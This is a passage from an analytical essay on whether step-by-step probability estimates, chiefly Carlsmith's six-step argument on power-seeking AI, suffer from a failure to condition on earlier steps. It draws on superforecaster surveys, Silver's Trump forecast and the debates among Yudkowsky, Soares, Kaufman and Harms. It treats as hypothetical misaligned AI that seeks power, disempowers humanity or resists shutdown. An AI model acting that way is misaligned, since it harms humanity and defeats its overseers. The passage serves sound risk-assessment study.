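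Non-expert 8 also gave two answers, "<.5% or 5%", this time at step 6. This forecaster had put disempowerment below 0.5%, so they may have meant the first answer as the joint probability and the second as the conditional one. But the wording is Carlsmith's. The original data had 0.01% for several of this forecaster's answers, and Carlsmith replaced them with what he thought the written review supported.

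For Non-expert 6, the product is 16%, which is higher than the stated 12%. Multiplying unconditional numbers usually makes this kind of estimate too low, so it would be an odd explanation here. A simpler explanation is that the forecaster may have changed the score for step 5 after working out the overall figure. If that score were 15% instead of 20%, the product would be 12.0%.

The two remaining disagreements are smaller in absolute terms. Non-expert 1 has a product of 2.8% and a stated figure of 5%. AI Expert 10 has a product of 0.005% and a stated figure of 0.1%. This expert gave two sets of forecasts, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. Multiplying averages gives a different result from averaging products, but this can explain only part of the gap, since no two sets of scores with those averages could have products averaging more than about 0.03%.

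Apart from Non-expert 6 and the ambiguous Non-expert 10, everyone whose figures disagree stated a higher overall probability than their scores imply. Garfinkel's private expectation was also higher. Unconditional scoring would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. A direct estimate can be much further above a product of 0.007% than below it. Catastrophes outside the six steps can only raise the total. The 5% in Carlsmith's report may also have raised the estimates of people whose own products were lower, and two of the six forecasters whose figures disagree stated exactly 5%.

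### Low scores at step 6

Of the twenty superforecasters who gave step 6 a single number, thirteen put it at 50% or higher and the other seven at 20% or lower. The two groups may have answered different questions, one estimating a conditional probability and the other an unconditional one.

The scores mostly rule this out. If only the answer at step 6 were unconditional, it could not exceed the product of the first five scores, but it does for all seven low scorers. AI Expert 7, for example, gave step 6 a score of 20%, while the first five scores multiply to 4%.

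The low scorers might instead have given unconditional probabilities at steps 4, 5 and 6. Each of these steps requires the one before, so unconditional probabilities can't rise from one step to the next. But five of the seven forecasters gave scores that rise at least once, though Expert 4's rise by only one point. The two whose scores never rise are Expert 9 and AI Expert 1, who gave 37.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%.

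Expert 1's scores are somewhat suspect because they are identical at steps 5 and 6, as one would expect from somebody who gave joint probabilities and thought that disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. If so, the overall probability should be 0.1%, about 10,000 times the product of the scores. But Expert 1 stated an overall probability of 0.000009%, close to the product of 0.00001%, so comparing the two figures would not reveal such a mistake.

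For most of the others, a low score at step 6 probably reflects a view about what would be lost, or about what counts as disempowerment. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a matter of ethics. So much of the difference between his 5% and the superforecasters' lowest figures may have nothing to do with conditioning.

### The question about the multiple-stage fallacy

Unlike the reviewers' form, the superforecasters' survey asked whether the product of the forecaster's scores differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The survey first explained the concern that splitting an argument into many steps biases the result downwards, and gave failure to condition on all the earlier steps as one possible reason.

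This was a sensible addition because it prompts people to make the comparison that Garfinkel volunteered only in a comment. It also specifies worlds in which all six steps are true, so someone who follows the wording and still gives a higher direct estimate can't attribute the difference to catastrophes outside the argument.

But forecasters were asked about the size and direction of a gap, not its cause. A forecaster who reports a higher direct estimate may have forgotten a condition, or may have been reluctant to give any step a score near 100%, another possible bias mentioned in the question. Forecasters could also tell from the introduction which direction the critics expect. And because the question came at the end of the survey, a forecaster may have calculated the product before making the "direct" estimate, and a result such as 0.04% may then have seemed about right.

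Carlsmith's spreadsheet has no column for these answers. They are in the individual reviews, and Good Judgment published 17 of those. Expert 4, whose answer would be the most useful, is one of the four forecasters who kept their reviews private.

### Why the group medians don't show a mistake

By May 2023, the superforecasters' median scores for the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the median overall probability was 1%. This fivefold gap doesn't necessarily mean that the group failed to condition each step on the earlier ones.

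This doesn't follow, because medians don't multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Imagine three forecasters and an argument with two steps:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

All three forecasters have conditioned and multiplied correctly. Their median overall figure is 18%, but the medians for the two steps multiply to 4%. If forecaster C had given 90% at both steps, the step medians would have multiplied to 81%, and the median overall figure would still have been 18%. The product of the step medians can therefore be lower or higher than the median overall figure even when nobody makes a mistake.

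In the superforecasters' data, the product of the medians was sometimes above the median overall figure and sometimes below it. In 2022 their median scores were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, about three times their median overall figure of 0.3%. The 2023 gap therefore doesn't prove that people failed to condition, because by the same reasoning the 2022 gap would prove the reverse.

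The individual scores from 2022 allow a better comparison. Twenty of the 21 forecasters scored every step, and when each forecaster's scores are multiplied together, the median of the 20 results is 0.14%. Multiplying the group's median scores for each step instead gives a figure more than six times as high, purely because the medians are taken before multiplying. An effect of that size could easily account for the fivefold gap in 2023.

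Eighteen of the forecasters also stated an overall probability. The median of the products of their step probabilities is 0.20%, and the median of their stated figures is 0.25%, so the gap almost disappears when both medians come from the same people. Most of them got their overall figure by multiplying, so the close match isn't evidence of good conditioning either.

The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2023 their median probability was 40% for AGI existing by 2070. Assuming that it does, their median was 6% for a loss of control over it destroying humanity or drastically curtailing its future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the 0.2% from Carlsmith's six steps.

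The questions are too different for this comparison to be a fair test of whether more steps produce lower numbers. The shorter version allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and it counts any loss of control, without requiring that incentives be strong or alignment be hard. The two versions also concern different technologies, and the same group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, twice the probability they gave to AGI existing by then. Finally, the 2.4% figure was calculated by multiplying medians.

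### Correlations between reviewers

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong converted the invited reviewers' scores to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and tabulated the correlation between each pair of steps. Reviewers who gave alignment difficulty a high score also tended to give disempowerment a high score. Scores for incentives and high-impact failures were also positively correlated.

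The contributor suggested that general beliefs influence several answers. For example, someone who expects AI's abilities to jump suddenly may think both that alignment will be hard and that an AI could take over quickly. The post argues that people rarely allow for such beliefs when they condition on earlier steps. Its author also warned readers to put almost no trust in the correlations, which come from only about a dozen people.

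The correlations measure how opinions vary from one reviewer to another. Even with thousands of reviewers, they wouldn't show whether any of them had conditioned, because that depends on how the steps are connected within one person's beliefs.

For example, suppose three reviewers give an early step probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. Each then gives a later step the same probability, correctly assuming that the early step has happened. The correlation between their scores for the two steps is perfect. Now suppose the later step can't happen without the early one, and all three reviewers forget to assume that the early step has happened. They would give the later step 4%, 16% and 36%. It would be wrong to multiply these by the early step's probabilities, but the correlation is still 0.99.

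The correlations do matter to a reader who is unsure which reviewer to believe. Suppose the reader accepts each reviewer's numbers as conditional and thinks the nine invited reviewers who scored every step are equally likely to be right. The right estimate is then 11.2%, which comes from multiplying each reviewer's scores together and averaging the nine products. Averaging the scores at each step first and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%.

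The first method gives half the correct figure because it weights the reviewers equally at every step. If the early steps come true, that is evidence for the reviewers who expected them to. Those reviewers also tended to give the later steps higher scores, so the reader should give their scores more weight at each stage. The reader can therefore make a conditioning error while combining the scores, even if none of the nine reviewers made one.

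## The dispute over whether conditioning on earlier steps is enough

A scorer can remember every earlier step and still adjust the later probabilities too little. Critics of step-by-step estimates think this happens so often that nobody should trust the method. The argument began with a forecast about an American election.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through: the crowded early race, a period of closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party's convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

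By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the remaining two left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky took this gap as evidence that something was wrong with Silver's reasoning. He accepted that a low figure in August 2015 might have been sensible, since Trump's success surprised almost everyone, but he objected to the 50% estimates. He thought Silver had probably imagined the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have imagined a Trump who had already been beating his rivals for months.

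Silver did remember to condition on the earlier stages. His discussion of a late stage, quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), begins "If Trump made it this far". He then predicts that the party would do almost anything to stop Trump, because the "Party Decides" theory of how parties choose candidates holds that they want reliable, electable nominees. But if Trump had made it that far, the party would already have failed to stop him several times, which is evidence against the theory. Silver seems to have assumed that the earlier stages had happened while keeping the belief that had made them look unlikely.

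The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to him. In August he needed an average over all the ways Trump might survive four stages, including narrow escapes. By March the bettors knew how Trump had survived them. If a narrow escape would have left Trump with a 40% chance and a convincing run with 74%, and the two were equally likely, the right number in August was 57%, which is still more than twice 25%.

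Correcting the last two stages still leaves the forecast too low. Four stages at 50% each and a 74% chance of passing the last two give 4.6%. In May 2016 Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable, as quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). By that standard, some of the first four numbers were too low as well. Silver thought that most of the problem may have been the lack of a statistical model, according to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016).

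### Three separate mistakes

Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for this pattern, in which someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a low probability for the event. He attributes the fallacy to three mistakes.

The first is that people multiply unconditional probabilities, or know they should condition but don't update far enough. Yudkowsky suspects that supposing Trump has won four stages changes people's beliefs much less than watching him win them.

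The second mistake is to overlook other routes to the same outcome, which is why Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a separate term for these routes. Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had contributed much to Silver's forecast.

The third is a reluctance to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The markets' 74% implied about a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky says those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. But anyone who refuses to give such numbers can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

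Only the first mistake is about conditioning, but the third can look just like it. Suppose a scorer understands that the earlier steps make the later ones nearly certain, but refuses on principle to give any step more than 80%. The combined probability of six steps can then be at most 26%. More practice at imagining the earlier steps won't help this scorer, who needs to learn that 97% is sometimes the right answer.

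Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't use the method at all. Others have since replied that the chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy. If the product is wrong as an estimate of the joint probability, at least one of the conditional probabilities is wrong. If they are all right but the total risk is higher than the product, the steps leave out some routes to the outcome. Either way, a critic should be able to say which number is wrong or which route is missing. Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss an estimate merely because it has stages, without identifying the error.

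### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed things that could go wrong, such as society collapsing or the company storing the body going bankrupt, and given each a probability. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

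Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his numbers were already conditional. In a footnote to the original post, he had described each guess as "conditional on everything above them not happening", and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed it. He also rejected the suggestion that he had wanted a low answer. He had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up, and says he would have signed up if his estimate had reached that threshold.

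Kaufman's footnote is ambiguous. It describes the number for bankruptcy as the chance that society survives but the company fails anyway, which is a joint probability. Suppose society has a 10% chance of collapsing, and the company fails in 20% of the futures where society survives. The conditional number is 20%, and the joint number is 18%. Because Kaufman was listing chances of failure, using the joint number would raise the estimated chance of success from 72% to 73.8%, so if he did confuse the two, the mistake made cryonics look slightly more likely to work.

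He conceded the more important point, that it is very hard to take in several surprising events one has only imagined, and called this a reason to give such predictions less weight. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky's essay was reposted, pointed out that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that everything up to and including long-term storage would go well. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded. More people would then be working on revival, and most of the remaining dangers would shrink. The commenter doubted that anyone could find all such explanations and adjust roughly 30 separate probabilities for them.

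Kaufman had made some adjustments of this kind. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulated brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation that could scan brains would very likely have cheap computers. This is good evidence that he conditioned at that step, but not that he conditioned enough at the others.

To defend the general method, he pointed to conversion funnels, which companies use to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. They estimate the share of viewers who click, then the share of those who open an account, and so on, and he said the results are much better than a single guess. But a company can count the people who reach each stage and see what they do next, so it has measured the conditional rates, as the commuter with the diary did. The success of funnels supports the chain rule, which nobody disputes, but is little evidence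 of whether people can supply the conditional numbers from imagination.

### Does the number of steps decide the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects to the six-step argument. If people try to seem "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps, he says, they will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three steps give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it was mostly a result of the method.

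A simple case shows that the arithmetic is right. If an event with a 50% chance is divided into six steps, the conditional probabilities must average about 89% for their product to stay at 50%. A scorer who instead gives 50% at every step gets a product of less than 2%, just because the event was divided. Dividing it does not distort the estimate if the scorer raises the conditional probabilities to match the number of steps.

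Carlsmith's figures don't fit Soares's explanation. If a pull towards 50% had produced them, cutting the argument from six steps to three should have made the product about eight times larger. Instead, it fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.55%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. Someone who adjusts two sets of probabilities until they agree will get similar products even if both are too low.

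A pull towards 50% also can't explain the superforecasters' low results. Half of the 20 complete sets from 2022 multiply to 0.14% or less, which is under a tenth of the 1 in 64 that six answers of 50% would give. These forecasters must have given some numbers well below 50%, which such a pull would have raised. They may still have updated too little.

### How far surviving the early steps should raise the later numbers

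Soares also argues that if events have already followed an unlikely list of stages for some time, some underlying force is probably driving them. The conditional probabilities of later stages should therefore get close to 1, so splitting the argument into more stages would hardly reduce the product. He thinks Silver's mistake was to miss this.

For example, a hypothetical candidate might have a 10% chance of being an exceptionally strong campaigner, who passes any stage with probability 95%, and a 90% chance of being an ordinary one, who passes with probability 45%. Before the first stage, he has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, as Trump did in Silver's forecast. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is a strong campaigner.

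| Stage | Chance he is strong, given that he has reached this stage | Chance he passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 55% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% |
| 4 | 51% | 71% |
| 5 | 69% | 79% |
| 6 | 82% | 86% |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.1%, about five times the 1.6% from using 50% throughout. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 68%, compared with 25% using 50% for each. A 10% initial suspicion that he was unusually strong is enough to produce this result, even if nobody thought him a likely winner at the start.

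Without a shared cause, the early steps coming true doesn't change the probability of the later ones. If a fair coin lands heads four times, the chance of two more heads is still 25%. If there was initially a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coin had two heads, the chance of two more heads rises only to 26%, because four heads are too little evidence to make such an unlikely explanation probable.

Bayes's theorem sets a limit here. If H is a possible shared cause and E is the event that all the earlier steps hold, then

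P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and since P(E | H) can't exceed 100%, P(H | E) can't exceed P(H) / P(E). Carlsmith gives his first three steps a joint probability of 20.8%. Supposing that they hold can therefore make any shared cause at most 4.8 times as likely. A cause he had put at 10% could rise to 48%, and one he had put at 2% could rise to about 10%. So Soares is right that the later numbers should go up when the steps share a cause, but they should become extreme only if that cause was fairly likely to begin with, if the early steps were very surprising, or if there are separate reasons to expect the later steps.

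### Making the shared cause a step

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require many separate things to be true. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. To estimate the probability of this, one should multiply small and nearly independent probabilities. But he admitted that if you won the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction had some strange foresight. The win would be far stronger evidence of this than four heads in a row, because it was much less likely to happen by chance.

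He concluded that the skill lies in dividing an argument into steps in the right places. When several steps depend on the same cause, that cause should be its own step. If the outcome depends mainly on whether Trump is a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate the probability of that directly, then add the probability that Trump wins without being one.

For the invented candidate this gives exactly the right answer. A strong campaigner passes all six stages with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and an ordinary one with probability 0.45⁶, or about 0.8%. The total is

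10% × 73.5% + 90% × 0.8% ≈ 8.1%

which matches the product of the rising numbers in the table. The forecaster no longer has to imagine being surprised four times and work out what to believe afterwards. Once the type of candidate is settled, the same 95% or 45% applies at every stage.

This only works if the forecaster can name the cause, which is harder with AI. Carlsmith's main candidates were a fast or concentrated take-off (a rapid rise in AI's abilities, or one confined to a few developers), society's general incompetence at handling danger, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general", meaning Yudkowsky. The first two could become steps, but the third is a different kind of cause. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much physical connection with when AI arrives or how well society responds. But if Yudkowsky had predicted trouble on all three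 and turned out to be right about two, that would be a reason to trust him on the remaining one.

A step like "Yudkowsky is right in general" is hard to score because the probabilities for later steps would have to be roughly the ones Yudkowsky would give. The forecaster ends up weighing one person's whole view against another's and shifting the weights when steps come true, as in the combined figure for the nine invited reviewers.

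Soares still disagreed, because he thought Carlsmith had divided the wrong outcome into steps. He accepted that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, meaning they need more separate things to be true, but he thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. As an example, he suggested humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give a 22.5% chance of survival, though he stressed that these weren't his real numbers.

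Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some of the three were missing. If the three together guaranteed survival, and humanity also survived in 30% of the futures where at least one was missing, the total probability of survival would be 46%. The objection applies equally to his own six steps.

Estimating both outcomes step by step is still useful, because updating too little on earlier steps lowers the probability of whichever outcome is divided into steps. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5.1% for catastrophe and Soares's 22.5% for survival would have 72% left over. Either the two lists leave out most of the ways things could go, or some of the conditional probabilities are much too low, but the leftover probability doesn't show which.

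### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

In a more recent exchange, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. He was reviewing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. He identified five stages at which humanity might escape this outcome and estimated a 2.6% chance that it would escape at none of them.

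| Stage | Chance that it saves humanity | Chance that nothing has saved humanity so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Current training methods align them | 70% | 27% |
| 3. More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. People notice the danger and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He denied committing the fallacy, writing, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He thought this case differed from Silver's because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, while misaligned AI and an absence of warnings still wouldn't come close to guaranteeing that everybody dies.

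Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not convinced. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he argues that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have updated enough. His best evidence is in the reasons given for stage 3, which assumes that the methods of stage 2 have already failed. Harms takes those methods to be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers people prefer. Yet one reason for optimism at stage 3 is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which Harms calls counting the same argument twice.

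A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that "RLHF" in the review was shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that his criticism had been too narrow, although another commenter thought the review didn't use the word consistently. The correction weakens his case against stage 2, since methods other than RLHF might work. But it makes the double counting at stage 3 worse, because if every current method has already failed, then training an AI in many different environments, another of the reasons at stage 3, may have failed too.

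Similarly, at stage 5, one reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for thinking an AI might be unable to kill everyone is that it might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. Harms points out that by this stage people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to stop it, so being seen may not matter.

The slip at stage 3 matters much more than the one at stage 5. Even if stage 5 offered no protection, the final figure would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply 2.9% on that assumption. Lowering stage 3 from 70% to 48% would raise that figure to 5%, and removing the arguments already counted in stage 2 might well lower stage 3 that far.

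Harms also objects to judging each stage from "the outside view", meaning by general considerations instead of the details of the world one has supposed. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they know nothing about, they get a 63% chance of extinction over the century. But surviving until 2093 would be evidence that superintelligence wasn't very dangerous. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% a year or zero, it averages 1% in the first year but falls to about 0.4% by 2093 if humanity survives that long, and the total over the century is 43%. Updating too little makes the danger look greater in this case because the steps lead to survival.

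Harms makes the same kind of mistake at stage 4. He lists five things that must go right for a shutdown to save humanity: the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must band together, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. Using Bentham's Bulldog's own arithmetic, he says that five things with an 80% chance each all happen only about a third of the time. But people who had noticed the danger and allied against it would probably be more likely to win and to agree on a ban. If the last three probabilities rose to 95%, the result would be 55%, close to the 60% that Harms calls "insanely overconfident".

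As a remedy, he proposes using two stages: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might turn out fine. That would remove most of the places where a scorer can forget a condition, but the second stage would then contain everything the two of them disagree about. Carlsmith warns in his report that a very short argument can hide how many separate things have to be true, so a scorer may gain accuracy at one point and lose it at another.

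### Telling too little updating from real disagreement

A probability for a later step that looks too low to a critic may reflect a different view of AI. Carlsmith thought this explained most of his disagreement with Soares. He was more optimistic about many separate things, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and society's ability to correct mistakes, so he gave "no" a substantial probability at steps where Soares was above 90% for "yes". If these reasons for optimism really are separate, the disagreement about AI is real. If they come from a general expectation that things tend to work out, several steps going badly in a row should weaken that expectation and raise all the later probabilities.

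A scorer's reasons are better evidence than the numbers of whether the scorer conditioned on the earlier steps. If a scorer gives a reason that those steps have already ruled out, as Bentham's Bulldog does with reinforcement learning at stage 3, that is direct evidence of a failure to condition. Kaufman's remark about cheap computers is evidence that he did condition, because he could only have thought of it by imagining the world in which the earlier steps had gone well. If a scorer explains why one step is little evidence about the next, as Carlsmith does in saying that timelines and the difficulty of alignment are largely unrelated, that suggests real disagreement. Soares's doubts about his own scores are harder to interpret, since he said he had probably updated too little but didn't name a reason he had overlooked.

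Outcomes would be better evidence, but we can learn little from one. Trump won the nomination, which was about three times as likely if his chance in March was 74% as if it was 25%. This favours the markets but is far from proof. A serious test would need many forecasts in which the early stages came true, to see whether the later stages then happened more often than the forecasters had said.

A forecaster's revisions can provide evidence sooner. By early January 2016, Silver had raised Trump's chance to 12% or 13%. Nobody had voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages, and Silver's original 50% per stage would have given him only a 6% chance. The new forecast implied an average of about 59% for each remaining stage. Either Silver had updated too little in August when he imagined Trump getting that far, or he had since learned something else, such as how weak the other candidates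 were.

With enough forecasts about unrelated events, one could tell these explanations apart. A correct conditional probability is an average over all the ways the condition might come true, so later upward and downward revisions should roughly balance when weighted by size. If forecasters nearly always revised upwards once the early stages had happened, they must have been updating too little beforehand. Carlsmith's argument can't provide such a test on its own. If APS systems become feasible and a hundred forecasters all raise their numbers for the later steps, they may all be reacting to the same news, in which case their revisions would provide little more evidence than a single forecaster's.

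## Ways to ask for conditional numbers and check them

Until outcomes are known, a scorer can only compare their own numbers with one another. They can do this in several ways, some of which also make the conditions harder to forget.

### A direct estimate made first

The easiest check is to write down the probability that all six steps hold before scoring any of them, and compare it with the product afterwards. The direct estimate should come first because someone who has just multiplied their way to 0.4% will find it hard to say what they would have guessed. The superforecasters' survey asked for their direct estimate only at that point.

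The direct estimate must also cover only catastrophes in which all six steps hold. Otherwise, it could reasonably differ from the product.

A gap doesn't show which step is wrong, but the scorer can narrow down the possibilities by making more direct estimates. They suppose that step 1 has happened and estimate the chance that all the others follow, then do the same supposing that steps 1 and 2 have happened, and so on. With Carlsmith's numbers, the chance of completing the chain should rise as follows.

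| Steps supposed true | Chance that all the remaining steps hold |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 24.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% |

A scorer with these numbers might imagine a world where alignment has turned out to be hard and find that 50% seems right, not 24.7%. In that case, at least one of the last three scores doesn't match what they believe.

This check misses any mistake that affects both numbers. For example, a scorer who can't take seriously the idea that alignment is hard will probably make low direct estimates too.

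### Testing two steps against the law of total probability

For any two steps A and B, one can ask for P(A), P(B | A), P(B | not A) and P(B). By the law of total probability, P(B) must equal the average of P(B | A) and P(B | not A), weighted by P(A) and 1 − P(A).

Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. They put the chance of a serious failure at 29% if alignment is hard, 5% if it isn't, and 29% overall. The overall figure should be the weighted average of the other two, which is 40% × 29% + 60% × 5%, or 14.6%, about half of what they gave.

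The scorer could have spotted the problem without arithmetic. P(B) has to lie between the two conditional numbers, and unless A is certain, it can equal one of them only if it equals both. By giving 29% twice, the scorer implied that hard alignment has no effect on the chance of failure, which contradicts the 5%.

At least one of the four numbers has to change. The next table shows the value each would need if the other three stayed the same.

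| Number to change | Original | Repaired | Product of P(A) and P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 40% | 100% | 29% |
| Failure, if alignment is hard | 29% | 65% | 26% |
| Failure, if alignment isn't hard | 5% | 29% | 11.6% |
| Failure overall | 29% | 14.6% | 11.6% |

All four repairs satisfy the law, but they don't all give the same product, so the scorer has to choose between them by going back to how they reached 29%. If they were thinking about the future in general and then reused the number, the second repair is right. If they were picturing a world where alignment is hard, the overall figure is wrong and the original product was correct.

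A computer could adjust all four numbers slightly until they were consistent, but that might make a good estimate worse to fit a bad one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar warning about forecasts by language models, and recommends using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to decide how to reconcile them.

The test catches a scorer who ignores the condition, but it can miss one who adjusts too little. If the scorer had given a 41% chance of failure when alignment is hard and 21% when it isn't, the weighted average would be 29%, as required. But multiplying the 41% by the probability that alignment is hard would give 16.4%, and the right answer in this example is 26%.

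It is also harder to use for later steps. At step 4, A stands for "steps 1 to 3 all hold", so "not A" covers worlds without APS systems as well as worlds where alignment is easy. Few people can give one sensible number for such a mixture, so it may be better to ask about each kind of world separately.

### Counting futures

Another approach is to ask the scorer to imagine 1,000 futures and say how many pass each step. On Carlsmith's figures, APS systems become feasible in 650 of them. In 520 of those, there are also strong incentives to build them, and in 208 alignment is hard as well. High-impact failures follow in 135, disempowerment in 54, and an existential catastrophe in 51. Dividing each count by the one before gives the conditional probability of that step, which for step 4 is 135 out of 208, or 65%.

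These counts are joint probabilities, which helps when steps are nested. A scorer who forgets every condition and just asks how many of the 1,000 futures contain disempowerment will still give the right count. The format also makes impossible answers easy to spot. If AI Expert 4's last three scores were unconditional, as they seem to have been, the counts would have been 70, 50 and 60, which is impossible because the 60 futures would have to be among the previous 50.

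Counting futures doesn't ensure that a scorer imagines the remaining ones properly. A scorer with 208 left may still judge them as if they were average futures and keep only 40. Showing very small risks also takes many more futures. AI Expert 8's overall figure of 0.000002% is one future in 50 million, and probably no one can picture that.

### Merging steps

An argument with fewer steps leaves fewer chances for error because the scorer has fewer conditions to remember. Carlsmith's appendix includes a three-step version, in which he gives 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty, and 20% for everything from deployment to existential catastrophe.

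Scoring both versions provides a check. Every future that passes all six steps also passes the three, and some futures pass the three without strong incentives, so the three-step figure should be at least as high as the six-step one. Carlsmith's three-step figure is slightly lower, at 4.55% against 5.14%. The last number in his three-step version would have to be 22.6% instead of 20% to reach 5.14%. He seems to have rounded to the nearest 5%, which easily explains the difference, but a large gap in this direction would mean that some of the numbers were wrong.

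He also rewrote both versions in positive terms, so that each step asks whether humanity escapes there, assuming it hasn't escaped already. The three-step answers are 35%, 65% and 80%. One can't multiply these to get the chance of escape. The chance of escaping at some point is

35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80% ≈ 95%

The positive wording can reveal whether someone's answers depend on which outcome the question names, but it doesn't prevent unconditional answers. A scorer who forgets the conditions at the last step will say that humanity has about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This implies a 5% chance of catastrophe at that step instead of 20%, which lowers the final risk estimate to about 1%.

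Carlsmith doubted that these versions removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. Randomly assigning people to different versions would be a better test.

If steps are merged, two people who say 10% and 50% for "everything from deployment to catastrophe" learn little about why they disagree. Merging makes most sense for steps that scorers struggle to separate, as Garfinkel did with high-impact failures and disempowerment. Carlsmith's numbers for those two steps would become a single 26%.

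### Conditional trees

A chain follows only the path on which every step comes true. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, also looked at what people expect when a step fails. It asked about human extinction by 2100 with AI as a direct cause.

The team began by interviewing 24 people, 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it substantially, usually one for each of three dates. The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk answered the questions at about one a minute, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions. The team used the results to choose a short list, added popular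 questions from a forecasting site, and ended up with 13 for a longer survey. They asked the same eight superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered three or six each.

For each event c, people gave P(c), the probability of extinction P(U), and P(U | c). The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen follows from these:

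P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c))

The survey software prompted people to revise their answers if P(c) × P(U | c) was greater than P(U), which would make this number negative. This check catches impossible answers but not the contradiction in the alignment example, which appears only when the scorer gives all four numbers independently.

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table shows how many times higher or lower people's estimates would be, on average, if each event happened.

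| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling, or using their money | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
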